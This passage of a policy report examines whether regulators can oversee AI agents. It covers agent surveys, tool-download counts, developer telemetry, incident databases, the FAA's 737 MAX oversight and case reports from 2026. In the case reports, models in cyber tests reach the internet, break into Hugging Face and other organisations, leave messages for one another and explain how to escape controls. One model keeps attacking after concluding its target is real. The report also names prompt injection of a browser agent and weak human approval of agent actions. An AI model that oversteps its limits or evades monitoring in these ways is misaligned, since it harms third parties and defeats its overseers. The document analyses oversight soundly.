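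Evidence of a skills shortage is stronger where agencies buy AI for themselves. US federal agencies reported more than twice as many uses of AI in 2024 as in 2023, according to the GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026). The auditors interviewed officials at the departments of defence, homeland security and veterans affairs and at the General Services Administration, which buys for the government. GovWin's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* reports that a shortage of data scientists and software engineers made it hard for these officials to define what they needed, understand the risks and judge suppliers' proposals. In Britain, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found in October 2025 that skills gaps were holding back AI in the public sector, according to Global Government Forum's *Skills gaps harming public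 sector AI adoption, warns UK spending watchdog* (2025).

Officials have to test a company's claims about its AI whether they are buying it or regulating it. Buyers have an advantage, because the company wants the contract. If agencies struggle to assess AI they are buying, regulators will probably find it even harder to assess a company that would prefer not to be investigated.

Some of the problems had little to do with staff numbers. The Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share certain results from an AI model with other authorities because its contract had not secured the rights to the data, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) adds that the agencies its auditors spoke to did not regularly record and share lessons from earlier purchases. Both faults would be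 easy to correct, but testing agents is harder. In a separate briefing, the GAO warned that many existing tests are unsuitable because they do not account for how an agent interacts with other systems, so an agency that hired enough data scientists would still have to wait for someone to develop better tests.

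## Surveys of the agents in use: what an outsider can observe

Even a regulator without data scientists can read what companies publish about their agents, count the tools that agents download, and collect press reports of accidents. Researchers outside the companies have tried all three.

### Thirty agents and what their developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, chosen from 95 candidates, as they stood on 31 December 2025. To qualify, an agent had to pursue broad goals with little supervision, choose its own tools and be able to change things on a computer. It also had to show some sign of real-world influence, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming skills. Twelve of the 30 are chat assistants with tools,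 such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five work mainly in a browser, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build agents for their own work.

These conditions favour well-known products. The recruitment agent in the earlier example would not have qualified, because it does only one kind of work. Neither would an agent that a company uses only internally.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields of information for each agent, and a colleague checked every entry. They used only public material and did not test the agents' behaviour. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and the researchers received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents.

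Staufer and colleagues graded autonomy from level 1, where the user makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only watches. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3, stopping after each set of actions to wait for the next instruction. Browser agents worked at levels 4 and 5, and some gave users no easy way to intervene before a task was complete. On the business platforms, autonomy was lower while an agent was being built than when it ran. Someone building an agent sets its triggers and limits by hand, at level 1 or 2. The finished agent works at levels 3 to 5, and may start work whenever an email arrives, with nobody involved.

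| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Developer publishes a safety document about the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Developer discloses no results of internal safety tests | 25 |
| No public information about third-party tests | 23 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit | 12 |
| No documented way to stop the agent, although it acts autonomously | 4 |
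| No documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI | 21 |

The four agents with their own safety documents are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page puts 13 of the 30 agents at the frontier of autonomy, so nine of those had no published safety evaluation of the agent itself. A document about the underlying model is a poor substitute, because much of the danger comes from tools and permissions added later. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, was among the most autonomous in the survey. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation or third-party tests of it, although security researchers had shown in 2025 that text on a malicious web page could give it commands.

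These numbers measure what companies disclose. A company that publishes nothing may still test its agent thoroughly, and the researchers wrote "none found" when they could not tell. The finding on usage monitoring seems to concern what users can see, so the developers of those 12 agents may keep detailed records. Noam Kolt, a senior author of the index, also co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, so the index is not fully independent support for that paper's argument. But the team archived its web sources, so anyone can check an entry against them.

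The survey also shows why website owners have trouble counting agents. Six of the 30 agents look to websites much like a person using Chrome, and only seven have published stable details that a site can use to recognise them. An online shop may therefore not know how many of its customers are people. Proposals for standard agent identifiers address this problem, but they depend on the cooperation of developers who now disguise their agents' traffic.

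### Counting tools instead of agents

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked the tools that developers publish for agents. Most large agent developers support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard released in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools. A developer packages one or more tools in a small program called a server, and often posts it online with a description. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected these servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery. Removing duplicates and unrelated code left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

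A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Human experts agreed with the model's classification for 81% of the tools they checked. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026, across the 3,854 servers for which Stein had monthly counts.

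Other writers have repeated this finding as if it described what agents do. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives both percentages without mentioning that they are based on downloads. A download shows that someone installed a server, but not that an agent ever used it. Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has eight tools that act and two that read, installing it adds eight to the count for action, even if the agent only ever reads.

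The data also overrepresent programmers. They leave out private copies, tools that run on another company's computers, connectors built into products such as Claude's own app, and tools that firms write for themselves. Stein warns that downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out. The share probably did rise, since he applied the same counting rule throughout and found an even larger increase among servers published by registered companies, from 21% to 71%. The size of the rise is less certain, because a few popular servers that each contain many action tools could inflate it.

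A regulator can use this method without asking any company for data. Stein tried it in a project with British financial authorities and found that the number of public servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A supervisor who saw that increase would know that developers were preparing agents to handle money, perhaps before anyone had complained. Public tools can also appear before the large companies offer their own. Someone posted an unofficial Google Calendar tool in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT.

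But the method is becoming less informative. Much of the growth in action tools came from tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The public listing for a cryptocurrency transfer tool makes its purpose obvious, but the listing for a browser tool doesn't show whether an agent will use it to book a train or empty a bank account. Stein adds that the method will stop working if agents start to build their own tools as they need them. In February 2026, 62% of new servers already showed signs that an AI coding agent had helped to write them.

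### What only the developer can measure

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records that outsiders don't have. The company analysed 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models, as well as sessions with its own coding agent, Claude Code. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

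Anthropic could also see how people supervised the agent. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for the most experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users were watching and stepped in when necessary, though they may also have been attempting harder tasks.

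Anthropic estimated that, among agents its customers had built, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard and 73% had some human involvement. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, whereas software and IT tools made up 90% of the server downloads in Stein's data. The two studies cover different users and count different things, but the gap suggests that a regulator relying on download counts could underestimate how much agents do outside programming.

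The company's later data make the 73% less reassuring. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In an experiment, a research firm replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a reason to publish results that made human approval look weak, because it was about to make auto mode the default instead. Even so, the number of actions a person approved is weak evidence of how many dangerous ones that person would have stopped.

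Anthropic itself sees only part of what agents do. It cannot reliably link the separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, so it sees individual steps rather than whole tasks. It cannot tell whether a trade the model ordered went through, or whether someone at the customer's company later reviewed the result. Many apparent thefts of data were probably security tests. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and privacy restrictions prevented staff from checking the underlying data by hand. Practitioners at the American workshops said that part of the difficulty lies in the methods, and Anthropic's experience supports this, since the company has the best access and still cannot follow most of its customers' agents from start to finish.

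Developers also decide which measurements to publish. OpenAI chose to report, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. This is some of the heaviest known use of agents, and the AI Agent Index excludes it because it happens inside a company.

### The growth in capacity to run agents

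Outsiders can use sales of computer chips to estimate the scale of agent use without any company's usage records. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculated for the research group Epoch AI in November 2026 that the combined capacity of all AI chips sold to date for running agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while their raw computing power had grown 2.6 times. Capacity for running agents grew faster because agents carry long records of their earlier steps, which newer chips handle much better.

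*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that the combined capacity of AI chips grew 4.6 times from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on growth between 4.2 and 5.1 times. When it checked its method on one model, a leading chip delivered only about half the calculated output. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, partly because the latest chip generation brought an unusually large improvement.

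Capacity is only a rough guide to use, since chips can stand idle or do other work. The same caution applies to an Epoch AI estimate, reported by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist. This figure is an upper bound and assumes the agents run on cheap models. But if the number of agent logs did grow 4.6 times in a year, the 36 officials in the earlier example would go from reading one log in 32,000 to one in about 147,000.

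### Models that run on a user's own machines

Anthropic can study its customers' agents because every request passes through its systems. Some developers instead let people download a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A business can then run the model on its own computers without sending requests to the developer. The developer therefore has no log to give a regulator and cannot cut off a customer whose agent causes harm. The business may keep a log, but officials first have to find the business, and they cannot do so by asking a handful of model providers for their customer records.

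The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, both chaired by Republicans, found in a November 2026 report that Chinese open-weight (downloadable) models were already widespread in the American economy but that much of their use was "hard to track".

One of the few public measures comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of OpenRouter's American traffic in August 2026. The committees warned that such data could greatly understate the use of Chinese models because it leaves out models run on private computers. The figure could also overstate the use of open models, because people who use OpenRouter are comparing models, often on price, and may choose cheap open ones more often than other Americans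 do.

The committees had to ask companies for more information, and Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, supplied written answers, documents and briefings. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses of such models. Anysphere had adapted a model from the Chinese company Moonshot and sold it as its own coding model, so even a list of the products a business buys might not reveal which models it runs.

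The chairs worried mainly about dependence on China and recommended building American models to compete. If those models were also downloadable, their developers would see just as little of how people used them.

Open-weight models can support capable agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities in October 2026. Stein's method counts tool downloads regardless of the model used, so it would detect some agents that run on open-weight models, but it would not show who operated them or what they did.

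### Incident databases and the missing rate of harm

Public databases of AI incidents are meant to record harm directly, but they depend heavily on the press. The OECD's monitor, which recorded the newsroom shop trial, relies mostly on published reports. So does the AI Incident Database, although it accepts submissions from anyone.

The collections also use different criteria, so their counts cannot be meaningfully added together. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, whereas the OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly have led to harm a "hazard". The onion contract that Anthropic's shop agents nearly signed might therefore be an incident in the AI Incident Database and a hazard under the OECD's definition. Staufer and colleagues list eight of their 30 agents as having known incidents or reported security concerns, a category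 that can include weaknesses that researchers demonstrated but no criminal ever used.

Products that attract more scrutiny are likely to have longer records of known problems. Claude Code, the only agent for which Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight safety fields, is among the eight agents with known problems. Moonshot's agent, which had information in just one field, is not. Moonshot's agent may be safer, or fewer people may have examined it and published their findings.

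Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many actions agents take. Suppose recorded incidents doubled in a year in which agents' actions grew 4.6-fold. Incidents per action would have fallen by more than half, unless journalists had lost interest and were covering a smaller share of incidents. Outsiders can see what companies disclose and that the use of agents is growing quickly, but they cannot tell from these databases whether agents are becoming safer.

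Surveys of the public avoid part of the problem, because they include people who had no incident to report. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026. They detected no increase in the share affected since the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But people can report only the attacks they notice, and they seldom know whether an agent was involved. A poll would miss the older applicants whom the recruitment agent turned down.

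Anthropic has come closer to measuring a rate of harm for its own product. It reviewed Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. To calculate a rate for all sessions, an outsider would need to know what share of sessions the system flags. If it flagged one auto mode session in 1,000, the 2.4% would amount to 24 harmful sessions per million, and if it flagged one in 100, to 240. Neither figure would include harms that the system missed. Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions flagged, but the AI Office, which supervises Claude Code in the EU, could ask for it.

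## Case reports: how regulators learned of the agent incidents of summer 2026

Incident databases rarely show how long a harm went unnoticed, or who knew about it before the press did. For two sets of incidents in 2026, the companies responsible published much of this information. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations, also during tests.

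Both companies had reasons to describe events in their own favour, and OpenAI worked on its response with outside lawyers. But the accounts contain embarrassing details, such as alerts that staff saw and set aside.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards and relied on keeping the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet, searched for the answers to their test at Hugging Face, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, did the rest.

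Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the company reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but not which model the agent ran on. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

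On 19 July, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert about unusual activity on the company's internal systems and stopped the tests. A day later, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI then realised, about a week after the break-in, that its models had probably carried it out.

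It had missed earlier chances. On 26 May agents reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team noticed such access and saw agents leaving messages for one another. On 27 June responders traced a security alert to the cyber tests but advised that the tests could continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software server. They shut the server down and fixed the flaws they knew of. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

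Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered this history in late August, and OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. The company's first public statement, on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), mentioned none of these signals.

More staff at a regulator would not have helped at this stage, because no rule obliged OpenAI to report agents that had harmed nobody outside the company. If such a rule had existed, with a 72-hour deadline like New York's, a report on the events of 5 July could have arrived as late as 8 July, when the agents were already getting out. A report on the alert of 27 June would have left about a week to intervene, but the official reading it would have had to spot a danger that OpenAI's own responders had missed with full access to the systems. The regulator would have needed a law covering near misses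 to receive the report, and expertise more than extra staff to recognise the danger.

Investigators could have made a small difference after 16 July. Someone who examined Hugging Face's evidence closely might have seen the OpenAI server name and telephoned OpenAI a few days before it found the link itself. But the evidence included more than 17,000 recorded events, which Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own computers. A public authority would need to have such a model ready before an incident.

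A lack of methods only partly explains this case, because OpenAI's products already had an automatic review system that would probably have helped, but the company did not use it in these tests. OpenAI later ran the system on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This was an easy check, since the company already knew that the records contained an attack, and it doesn't show how many false alarms the system would have raised.

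### Three intrusions found by searching old records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in all, six of which had led to intrusions.

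The instructions for these tests told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment. The models then attacked real organisations as if these were part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The newest of the three models stopped once it had concluded that its target was real, but the oldest carried on after reaching the same conclusion.

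The earliest intrusions took place in April, 12 to 16 weeks before Anthropic found them. On 27 July it told the two victims it could reach, neither of which had noticed the intrusions. It was still trying to contact the third when it published its account.

A regulator with more inspectors would almost certainly have missed these intrusions too. No victim had complained, and Anthropic could not have reported intrusions it did not know about. An inspector who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. At half an hour per run, the 36 officials in the earlier example would have needed almost 15 months to read all the runs. Anthropic found the incidents in two days, presumably with software, because it knew from the Hugging Face case what to look for.

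After 21 July, an authority could have used the same knowledge to order every developer of advanced models to search its test records for unexpected internet access. This would have required legal power but very few staff. Anthropic did the search without an order, while Google did not disclose its similar intrusions until September.

The technical remedies were also fairly simple. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The company had the means to do both, but neither it nor Irregular knew the connection was open.

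### What the Commission knew in July

European Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed it of the incidents before making them public, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*. OpenAI linked the break-in to its models on 20 July and announced this the next day, so it must have told the Commission within about a day.

| Step | Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic's three intrusions |
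|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | From April |
| Victim notices | By 16 July | Two victims had not; third not yet reached |
| Developer links it to its model | 20 July | 23–24 July |
| Developer tells victim | 20 July | 27 July |
| Commission hears from developer | 20–21 July | Between 23 and 30 July |
| Developer tells the public | 21 July | 30 July |

Most of the delay came before the developers knew that their own models were responsible. Once they knew, they told the Commission within days.

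At that point the Commission could do little except make requests. The Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year, Soares explains, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement and three days after Anthropic's. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe had responded to the first case with "silence". The law's timetable mattered more than staffing, because an AI Office of any size would have lacked the power to demand documents in July.

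The new powers were also poorly suited to the case, because the research model that caused most of the damage had never been on the market. OpenAI had stopped running it by 25 July. The office could still examine GPT-5.6 Sol and demand records.

### The requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the requests covered how providers were meeting their duties under the Act, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. So the first requests were a general check on the industry and did not focus on the two incidents.

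Sources disagree about when regulators first sent a request about the incidents themselves. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report of 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the Commission contacted both companies in October about the incidents. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that the specific questions had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

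Virkkunen's date for the formal questions is the most reliable, because she was speaking on the record three days later about her own department. The Euronews report probably concerned the August requests, which already covered security, including whether companies tested models in environments the models could not leave. Virkkunen had described those requests in two speeches that month. Bloomberg's sources may have meant the same requests or an informal approach. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports two requests to each company, which fits one in August and one in November.

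The Commission's November questions were basic. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that newer models are technically harder to monitor.

KultureGeek, a small French technology site, says the replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission had not done so by 6 December, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that officials were still assessing the replies.

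The AI Office therefore had its powers for 14 weeks before it formally asked how many incidents there had been. It may have wanted to read the answers to its general requests first, and its 38-person safety unit had replies from more than 30 companies to get through. This explanation is more plausible than a shortage of staff to write the questions, since a few officials could have drafted them in an afternoon.

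Legal doubts may also have slowed the Commission. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers tests at all, although Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Political concerns may have slowed it too. An EU official had admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers on American companies. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Donald Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price".

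More staff would be most useful now that the answers have arrived. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three think tanks and their supporters point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and call on the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. If OpenAI says it found no other serious break-ins, someone has to judge whether it searched properly, which could mean going through many test records with software that the AI Office may not have. Anthropic was arranging for METR to review all the transcripts of its incidents. The AI Office could ask for METR's findings, but it would still need people able to judge whether the review was thorough.

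### Virkkunen's account

At the same meeting with journalists, Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she explained that these and other companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

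Virkkunen's account is compatible with what the officials said in July, because they were talking about two disclosures and she was talking about several months of incidents at several companies. A commissioner has an interest in showing that companies tell her too little, but admitting that her officials found out from newspapers did not flatter the Commission. Her remark about the companies also fits the evidence, since OpenAI took about a week to recognise its models' work and Anthropic about three months.

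She told DN that companies must always report any incident, but the Act requires them to report only serious ones. The companies may therefore not have had to report some of the cases that the Commission read about. A larger office could have asked its questions sooner, but it could not have obtained information that the companies themselves lacked. They lacked it for several reasons. The letter that US state attorneys general sent to OpenAI in August cites press reports that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the amount of data that tests produced, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests.

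### Waiting for Mythos

The Commission also had to wait for access to a model it wanted to test. In May it said OpenAI had voluntarily offered access, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to KFGO. In June, Virkkunen said model access would become mandatory from August where necessary. By then Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, Agence Europe reported.

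Despite the offer of access, US export control orders delayed the EU's test of Mythos for months, and an EU official admitted that the same problem could arise again, according to The New Indian Express. Even now that the AI Office can demand access, an American export order could force a company to choose between breaking American law and refusing a European request. Fining the company would not lift the order. Recruiting more engineers would help the EU finish its tests faster once it had the model, but would not help it get the model sooner.

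Earlier access for European testers would probably not have prevented the summer's incidents. Mythos 5 carried out one of Anthropic's three intrusions, and the testers might have learned how far it would go to complete a task. But they would have been examining the model, and the direct cause was an open internet connection at Anthropic's testing partner.

### Responses in the United States

American states acted faster than the EU, using older laws. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 14 other states wrote to the company. They demanded that it preserve 11 categories of records, protect whistleblowers and stop running this kind of cyber test until it could show that it did so safely. They also warned that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. California and New York did not sign, despite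 having new AI laws.

Alabama opened a formal investigation on 21 August, three days before the AI Office sent its first requests. The state is examining whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products broke state consumer-protection laws, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). It is uncertain whether those laws cover the incident, because the main model was not a product, the victim was another technology company, and OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

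The states' speed suggests that an authority does not need many AI specialists to open a case. The states relied on press reports and on what the two companies had published. In their letter, they asked OpenAI to keep any messages in which agents had explained how to escape its controls, because journalists had written about such messages. But they obtained no new facts from the letter, and preserving evidence is only the first step towards understanding it. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI promised to share its technical report with the relevant government authorities. OpenAI also promised to publish its findings, so the technical report alone would give officials little that the public could not read.

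The demand to stop the tests also has a drawback, because OpenAI runs them to find out what its models can do before release. European signatories of the code of practice have promised to test their own models. An authority that understood the test environment might have asked for better isolation instead of a halt.

Federal bodies played a smaller visible part. The attorneys general say that Hugging Face reported the break-in to the FBI. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Criminal investigators usually look for a person who intended the crime, and there may be no such person in this case. Members of Congress proposed requiring developers to install a kill switch,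 Soares reports. A kill switch would not have stopped the break-in unless someone at OpenAI had noticed in time to use it.

### Incidents that nobody reports

The authorities learned of all these cases because somebody first noticed something. Hugging Face had good monitoring and chose to publish. OpenAI's disclosure then gave Anthropic a reason to search. If Hugging Face had been as unaware as the victims in Anthropic's cases, OpenAI's alert of 19 July might still have exposed the agents, but Anthropic might have had no reason to go back through its records from April.

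The list may still be incomplete. OpenAI's July updates mention four accounts on other services that its models used during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more from other tests. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* says in passing that OpenAI's models also compromised systems controlled by the Australian and Canadian governments, but the July updates do not mention this.

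Incidents during tests are also easier to reconstruct than harm by an agent in ordinary use. The developer sets up the test and keeps the transcripts, so Anthropic could look back more than three months. It usually keeps customers' data for no more than 30 days, so a similar search of customers' agents in July might have found nothing from April.

However, both companies had removed safeguards that their customers' agents have. OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The break-ins are therefore a poor guide to how often customers' agents attack anyone.

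These cases are an even poorer guide to harms that are harder to notice. Hugging Face had a security team looking for intruders, and even a victim without one can confirm an intrusion from its own records once somebody points it out. The older applicants in the recruitment example could not confirm from their own records that they had been harmed, even if somebody told them.

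## Histories of oversight in aviation, driverless cars and automated trading

The EU's AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, too short a time to show whether it can keep up with software that acts on its own. American regulators of aircraft, cars and share trading have supervised such software for longer, and official inquiries describe what the regulators knew about it and when. Governments usually order inquiries after disasters, so these documents record many more failures than successes. They also lack a control group to compare the failures with.

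### Aircraft that the manufacturer helps to certify

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new American airliner. A design involves more calculations and tests than the agency's engineers can check, so the FAA lets the manufacturer's employees do part of the checking on its behalf. World of Aviation reports that Boeing used this programme, called Organization Designation Authorization, to certify its 737 MAX. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees. The programme gives the FAA the opinion of engineers who know the aircraft better than any official could, but critics cited by Good Morning America said it created a conflict of interest, since the people who judge the aircraft work for the company selling it.

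The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, was an update of an airliner from the 1960s. Boeing had added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, false readings triggered the software repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

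Boeing had not classed MCAS as a safety-critical system. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* of September 2020 concluded that Boeing had played down the software to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote that report, but the Department of Transportation's Inspector General also found that the FAA had misunderstood the software. The Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established procedure, and that limitations in the FAA's own guidance had contributed to the misunderstanding. The agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reported that the procedure was also poorly suited to assessing new systems in an old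 model.

Some of the missing knowledge was already inside the FAA. The Inspector General reported in June 2020 that Boeing made MCAS more powerful during flight testing. The agency's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not. A larger staff would not have solved this problem, and might have made it worse by spreading the knowledge over more people.

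FAA managers also overruled their own technical specialists "at the behest of Boeing", according to the House findings summarised in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). After the first crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change the software. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first. By then the FAA had the information and expertise to see the danger, so its decision to let the MAX keep flying is better evidence of misjudgement, or of too much deference to Boeing, than of a shortage of capacity.

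In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that moves the flight controls without the pilot's input. The Act still allows the FAA to delegate work to large manufacturers, but the agency must approve the individual employees who do it. Two months later, the Inspector General made 14 further recommendations. The FAA accepted them all, but the auditors doubted that its oversight could identify the next serious risk at Boeing.

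The next serious failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing's inadequate training and supervision. It also criticised the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct repeated lapses in recording the removal of parts. The reforms of 2020 had dealt mainly with design, so they were unlikely to prevent this.

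The FAA then limited production of the MAX to 38 a month and sent more inspectors to the factories. In autumn 2025 it raised the limit to 42 and let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for new aircraft. That year the FAA lost 2,137 employees, leaving it with about 44,200, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said none of the department's cuts affected safety-critical staff.

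Flying has become much safer over the long run, despite the failures at Boeing. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Better engines, pilot training and air traffic control all contributed, so these figures do not isolate the effect of regulation. Still, they show that flying can become very safe even when manufacturers know much more than their regulators.

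The EU's rules for advanced AI models also rely on the developer's own tests. They give the regulator less control in one respect, because the FAA's delegates formally act for the agency and must apply its standards, whereas an engineer who tests a model for its provider works only for the provider. A closer copy of the American system would let the AI Office approve particular employees and question them directly. Such an arrangement can still fail, as it did with the 737 MAX, if the company decides which parts of the product deserve attention.

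### Crash reports from driverless cars

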